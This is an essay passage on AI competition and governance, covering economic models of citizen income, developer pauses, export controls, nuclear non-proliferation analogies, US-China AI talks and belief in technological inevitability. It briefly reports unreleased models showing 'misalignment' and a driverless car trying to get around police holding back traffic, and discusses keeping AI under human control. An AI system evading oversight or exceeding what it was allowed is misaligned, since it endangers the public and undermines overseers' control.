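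Beren Millidge's talk at a later workshop, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Beren, 2026), asks how human values might survive in a world of many competing AIs. One commenter on the LessWrong version took him to suggest that competition might favour friendship, play, curiosity and even democracy, but doubted this, partly because AIs could merge or copy themselves. People make friends partly because they need help that they can't provide for themselves. An AI that needed help might run another copy of itself instead.

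Supporting people may be cheaper than this debate suggests, depending on how a country pays for it. Suppose a fully automated economy produces £100 billion a year and grows by 30% a year if it reinvests everything. Its neighbour is the same size but spends a fixed £20 billion a year on its citizens and reinvests the rest. With continuous growth, the neighbour's relative size in the long run is:

1 − (fixed spending ÷ starting output) = 1 − 20/100 = 80%

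A country that gives its citizens a fixed £20 billion a year falls behind its rival early, then stays at about four-fifths of the rival's size because the £20 billion becomes a tiny share of its output. If it instead gives them 20% of its output every year, it grows by 24% a year rather than 30%, and its size relative to the rival halves about every 12 years.

Even fairly strong competition could therefore allow everyone a comfortable fixed income, though a fixed share of a growing economy would be much harder to keep. Citizens with only the fixed income would control a shrinking share of output. Once the economy had grown a hundredfold, their £20 billion would be 0.2% of output.

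## Who could choose, and by what means

Competition may allow an arrangement that pays everyone an income, but people can choose it only if someone can set up the payments and protect them afterwards. That someone might be a single developer, a national government, the United States and China acting together, or a wide coalition.

### What a single developer can change

A developer can decide alone which systems to train, when to release them and who may use them. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued that its own safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause. Both companies were taking steps such as slowing some releases or giving selected partners early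 access, but neither stopped all its work.

Rivals can undo most of what one company achieves by stopping development. The best models of the three leading companies are so close in capability that customers of one could switch to another within days. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted a coordinated way to slow or pause development. According to a Fudan University analysis of Anthropic's report, the company did not propose to pause alone because it would fall behind technically and commercially without making the world much safer. The pause Anthropic described would cover leading laboratories in several countries at once, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped.

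Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' choice about slowing down to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. If the comparison is right, companies will break a promise to stop unless someone can punish them. But a company might prefer to stop if it could be sure that the others had stopped too. Reliable information about its rivals would then matter more than a threat of punishment.

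Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours in September 2026. This suggests that they would rather slow down together than race, but they gave up little by endorsing a slowdown. Huamani and Chan (2026) noted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any of them could in theory slow down at any time, and that competition, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition stood in the way of a joint effort. OpenAI also said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work. That is somewhat better evidence of its intentions, because delaying a share sale can cost a company money.

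### If others would build it anyway

A developer who agrees with Barnett and colleagues that full automation is coming anyway might conclude that refusing to take part would change nothing.

A developer's refusal to supply a system can matter even if a rival later supplies a similar one. Suppose a ministry asks a developer for software that decides benefit claims without caseworkers. The developer refuses, and a rival supplies similar software a year later. If the ministry handles 400,000 claims a year, people decide 400,000 claims that software would otherwise have decided. Parliament also has an extra year to give claimants a right to a hearing. The rival may charge a different price, and it may keep control of the software or hand it over to the ministry. Its system may or may not give reasons for rejecting a claim. The next developer to get such a request will also know that a competitor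 has refused one.

The change in date may be small. In *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, which presents excerpts from his 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe argues that AI breakthroughs can't come before computing power is cheap enough to use them, and are unlikely to come much later, because by then any doctoral student could afford the experiments.

Safeguards can also change for the worse, and careful developers often give this as their reason for staying in the race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company would run a 1% risk of disaster and its careless rival 3%. If the careful company drops out, the risk is 3%. If it stays, each has an even chance of finishing first, but the rival hurries and tests less, which raises its risk to 5%. The average of 1% and 5% is again 3%, so staying has not reduced the risk. Whether the careful company does good by staying depends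 on how much it speeds up everyone else, and we can't learn that from its own safety record.

A developer needs a justification for taking part even if its refusal would change nothing. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that were an excuse, neither would have done wrong. Parfit concluded that each acts wrongly because together they kill him. Similarly, if five companies each build something harmful because the other four would, each is using the others' conduct as its excuse.

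A developer may believe that its product does more good than harm, as Barnett and colleagues do, but it then has to defend that belief as its justification. Replaceability affects how much difference one company makes, but it can't make a harmful project acceptable.

### What a national government can change

A government has most control over AI that has to operate on its territory, and a state or province can use this power too. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune reported that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides throughout the United States, though its cars kept running on city streets. No rival state could undo the ban by hosting the rides itself, because they have to take place on California's roads.

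The ban changed deployment but not the cars' abilities or Waymo's ownership. It may also have led to more injuries. In Waymo's own analysis, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Governments have less control over work that can cross borders. If a country bans its law firms from using AI to draft contracts, clients can send the work to a firm abroad. A government can also try to control which other countries have the technology, as China and the United States now do.

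In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft exempts technology that is already public. It would cover restricted models that companies deploy overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Foreigners could therefore keep using a restricted Chinese model, though its owner could still cut them off. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported that exporters must register in advance until the ministry issues a final list.

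American controls concentrate on chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November the Commerce Department again tightened limits on China's access, including to data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. The most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there had been few orders. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that earlier in the year Washington had approved sales of the H200 and Beijing had held them up because its leaders put self-reliance first. Controls on a rival can encourage it to build its own supply. Bessent thinks China's chips are many years behind, but its best models are only months behind.

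### Bans on machines and encryption

Barnett and colleagues cite British machinery, American encryption and nuclear weapons as evidence that governments can't keep a powerful technology from others. The machinery and encryption cases mostly support this claim.

Britain banned exports of textile machinery from the late eighteenth century and also forbade skilled workers to emigrate. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, left for the United States in 1789, having memorized the designs. By the end of 1790 he had a water-powered spinning mill running in Rhode Island. It relied on a machine that Richard Arkwright had patented in 1769, so Americans got it about two decades late. The ban may explain part of the delay, but so may the war of independence and a shortage of American mechanics. Britain let its artisans emigrate freely from 1824 and dropped the machinery ban in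 1843.

The American government treated strong encryption as a weapon, and companies needed a licence to export it. In 1993 it also promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let officials decode calls. In the best-known case against a developer, the government investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann for three years but never charged him, although Barnett and colleagues write that it prosecuted developers. Zimmermann's supporters printed his program as a book, which they could legally export. The Clipper Chip found few buyers, and in 2000 the government lifted most of the export rules.

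Those rules still affected what people used. For years, American companies could freely export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about a trillion. In 1995 a French researcher took eight days to find one by trying values on borrowed computers. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values. Millions of people abroad therefore had weak encryption even though the methods for stronger encryption were public. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could still make many websites use the old export keys. The government failed to contain the capability but changed how companies deployed it, mostly for the worse.

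Barnett and colleagues add that Catholic monarchies tried to control the printing press but could not stop Protestantism. This is true of Europe as a whole, but in Spain and Italy censorship and the Inquisition kept Protestants to a tiny minority. A determined government could therefore limit the effects of printing within its own borders.

### Why few countries have nuclear weapons

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. About thirty countries have explored acquiring them, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Barnett and colleagues are right that nobody prevented the development of nuclear weapons and that several states still stockpile them. But they describe these states as "many countries" when there are only nine, and the world's total stockpile has fallen by more than four-fifths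 since the 1980s.

Two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, began the main effort to limit the number of nuclear-armed states. Neither wanted more of them, so in 1967 the two submitted identical drafts of a non-proliferation treaty. About 190 countries eventually joined. Those without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear states would pursue disarmament.

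It is hard to say how much the treaty contributed, because countries that never wanted a bomb could sign without giving anything up. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu accounted for some countries being more inclined to join than others, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The treaty did not stop Iraq, which ran a secret programme while a member, or North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

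Pressure from powerful allies also mattered. In the 1970s South Korea was planning to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for weapons. It gave up the purchase after the United States threatened to reconsider its military and economic support. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argues that the threat of American sanctions deterred many countries from starting nuclear weapons programs. Researchers easily miss these successes because the sanctions that governments impose fall on the few states willing to endure them.

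AI would be harder to limit in this way. Making a nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce and which inspectors can look for, while anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. Dafoe also cites an Epoch AI estimate that better methods cut the cost of training a model to a given capability about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years. Dafoe hopes that responsible holders of the newest models could use them to defend everyone against misuse of older ones, but warns that attacks with biological weapons may be much cheaper than any defence.

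Limiting the number of holders also does little to give everyone else influence. Non-nuclear countries have no veto over what the nine nuclear-armed countries do with their weapons, and if only a few states or companies held the best AI, everyone else would depend on them.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The two countries receive about four-fifths of the world's new AI computing power, so together they could slow development far more than either could alone. Other countries could continue, but with much less computing power. Each government would have to trust the other to slow down, or find a way to check that it had.

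Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described the two countries' first AI dialogue, held in September 2026 while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. After President Xi's state visit that month, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also reported the channel. These commitments to talk don't restrict what either country may build or use.

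Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China's official account had one line on the AI talks, which called for closer communication and for keeping AI "always under human control". Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without explaining them. Bessent went further in a television interview reported by AsiaOne, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

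These two descriptions differ, because a drone that chose a single vehicle to destroy without human approval would break a rule about any military decision but perhaps not a rule about major actions. Voice of America reported that neither version appeared in a written statement after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

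Two years earlier, in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi had at least affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The affirmation appeared in the White House's statement, and the Chinese government's summary echoed it, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. Neither text provided for inspections.

Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. That seems optimistic, because waiting for a human costs time in battle.

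Thorbecke expects more from each side's self-interest than from a formal accord. She reports that Tencent published an 81-page safety report on its latest model, including evaluations by outsiders, and that Moonshot reduced its model's hacking abilities. Developers had previously published safety reports for only 3.6% of 857 model releases since 2021. She also thinks the Communist Party has little reason to let machines escape its control. But if the Party keeps AI under human control, that control may be its own, and the talks don't cover who owns AI, who receives its income or whether citizens can remove the people in charge of it.

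### What a wide coalition could change

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, because they believed no company or country could easily slow down alone. The Decoder observed that such tools did not yet exist and that the signatories disagreed with one another. These employees have unusual bargaining power because their companies can't yet replace them. But the signatories wrote that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, so this power may not last.

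A coalition of voters could aim at AI's income instead of its pace. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman proposed that large American companies hand over 2.5% of their value each year in shares, which a fund would distribute to every adult citizen along with money from a tax on land. If companies issued new shares for this and the public kept them all, its stake after n years would be:

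public share = 1 − 1.025⁻ⁿ

That is about 22% after ten years and half after 28. Congress has not adopted the plan. If citizens sold their shares to cover living expenses, the public stake would grow more slowly or not at all.

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe, Dafoe and others suggested that AI companies promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Signing would cost a company little while such profits were unlikely, but the clause binds only those that sign. Companies can also remove voluntary limits, as OpenAI did. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. In 2025 it removed the cap, and the nonprofit received a stake of about a quarter in the company instead.

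A government can also buy shares. Norway's public fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed companies. If listed AI companies earned $1 trillion a year, the fund's part would be $15 billion, or roughly $2,700 for each Norwegian. India has about 250 times as many people, so to give each the same amount it would need more than three times all the shares that exist. Most of the world could share in AI's income on that scale only if the countries where the companies are based agreed to tax them and send the money abroad, and few voters have ever supported transfers of that size.

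Those who receive such an income also need a way to defend it. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who promised to restore the full payment, but in most years the legislature has approved a smaller one.

### What belief in inevitability does

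People may not look for ways to change an outcome they think is certain. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six US Senate subcommittee hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach chose early hearings because Winner had argued that people have the most freedom over a technology when it is new, before investments and habits fix its use.

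Winner's example was a tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed with public money. The harvester eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. When an organisation representing farm workers sued, many people dismissed the critics as enemies of progress instead of asking who had gained from the machine.

Leach found a similar attitude in the Senate. William Dally of Nvidia testified that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker said nobody could put it back. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, compared AI to a gold rush and said of a proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach concludes that this belief kept senators from considering laws to slow AI or limit the power of the companies developing it.

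The quotations show that senators held the belief, but not that it changed what they did. Leach argues that they took up the industry's ideas, but Booker used the genie metaphor in the first hearing, before Dally used it in the third. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley also proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to get a licence from an independent body, which would have seriously limited the companies. Congress passed neither a pause nor strict regulation, though belief in inevitability may have removed only the pause from discussion.

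Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, argues that two essays from 2024, one by Altman and one by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both treat general AI as the next stage of history, so that other futures never come up for discussion. The study does not examine the essays' effect on readers. Neither man remained committed to the fastest possible pace. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reported that Amodei published an essay in September 2026 urging companies to slow down, and that Altman was among those who agreed.

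Dafoe answers the complaint that talk of inevitable AI deprives citizens of agency by saying that "a naive model of what's possible" does reformers no good. He thinks a push in one direction can provoke an equal push back, so history is not just the sum of everyone's efforts. He therefore advises reformers to find out what resistance they will face and work where their efforts will last. For example, a union could persuade a ministry to keep its caseworkers this year, but the finance ministry would return to the question in every budget. A legal right to a human hearing would be harder to win but also harder to remove. Dafoe works for a leading AI developer, which benefits if critics think they can't stop it, but his advice is useful to those critics too.

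His own attempt to steer AI shows how difficult this can be. He promotes research on making AI systems better at cooperating, and expects the benefits to outweigh the harms. But he acknowledges that cooperation can hurt those it leaves out. If AI systems learn to deal with one another much better than with people, people could lose their place as trading partners and decision-makers.

An accurate view of resistance can also make reformers more ambitious. Kennedy had good reasons to expect many more nuclear states, since the technology was spreading and a bomb offered an enormous military advantage. He used the forecast to argue for negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and within months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban.
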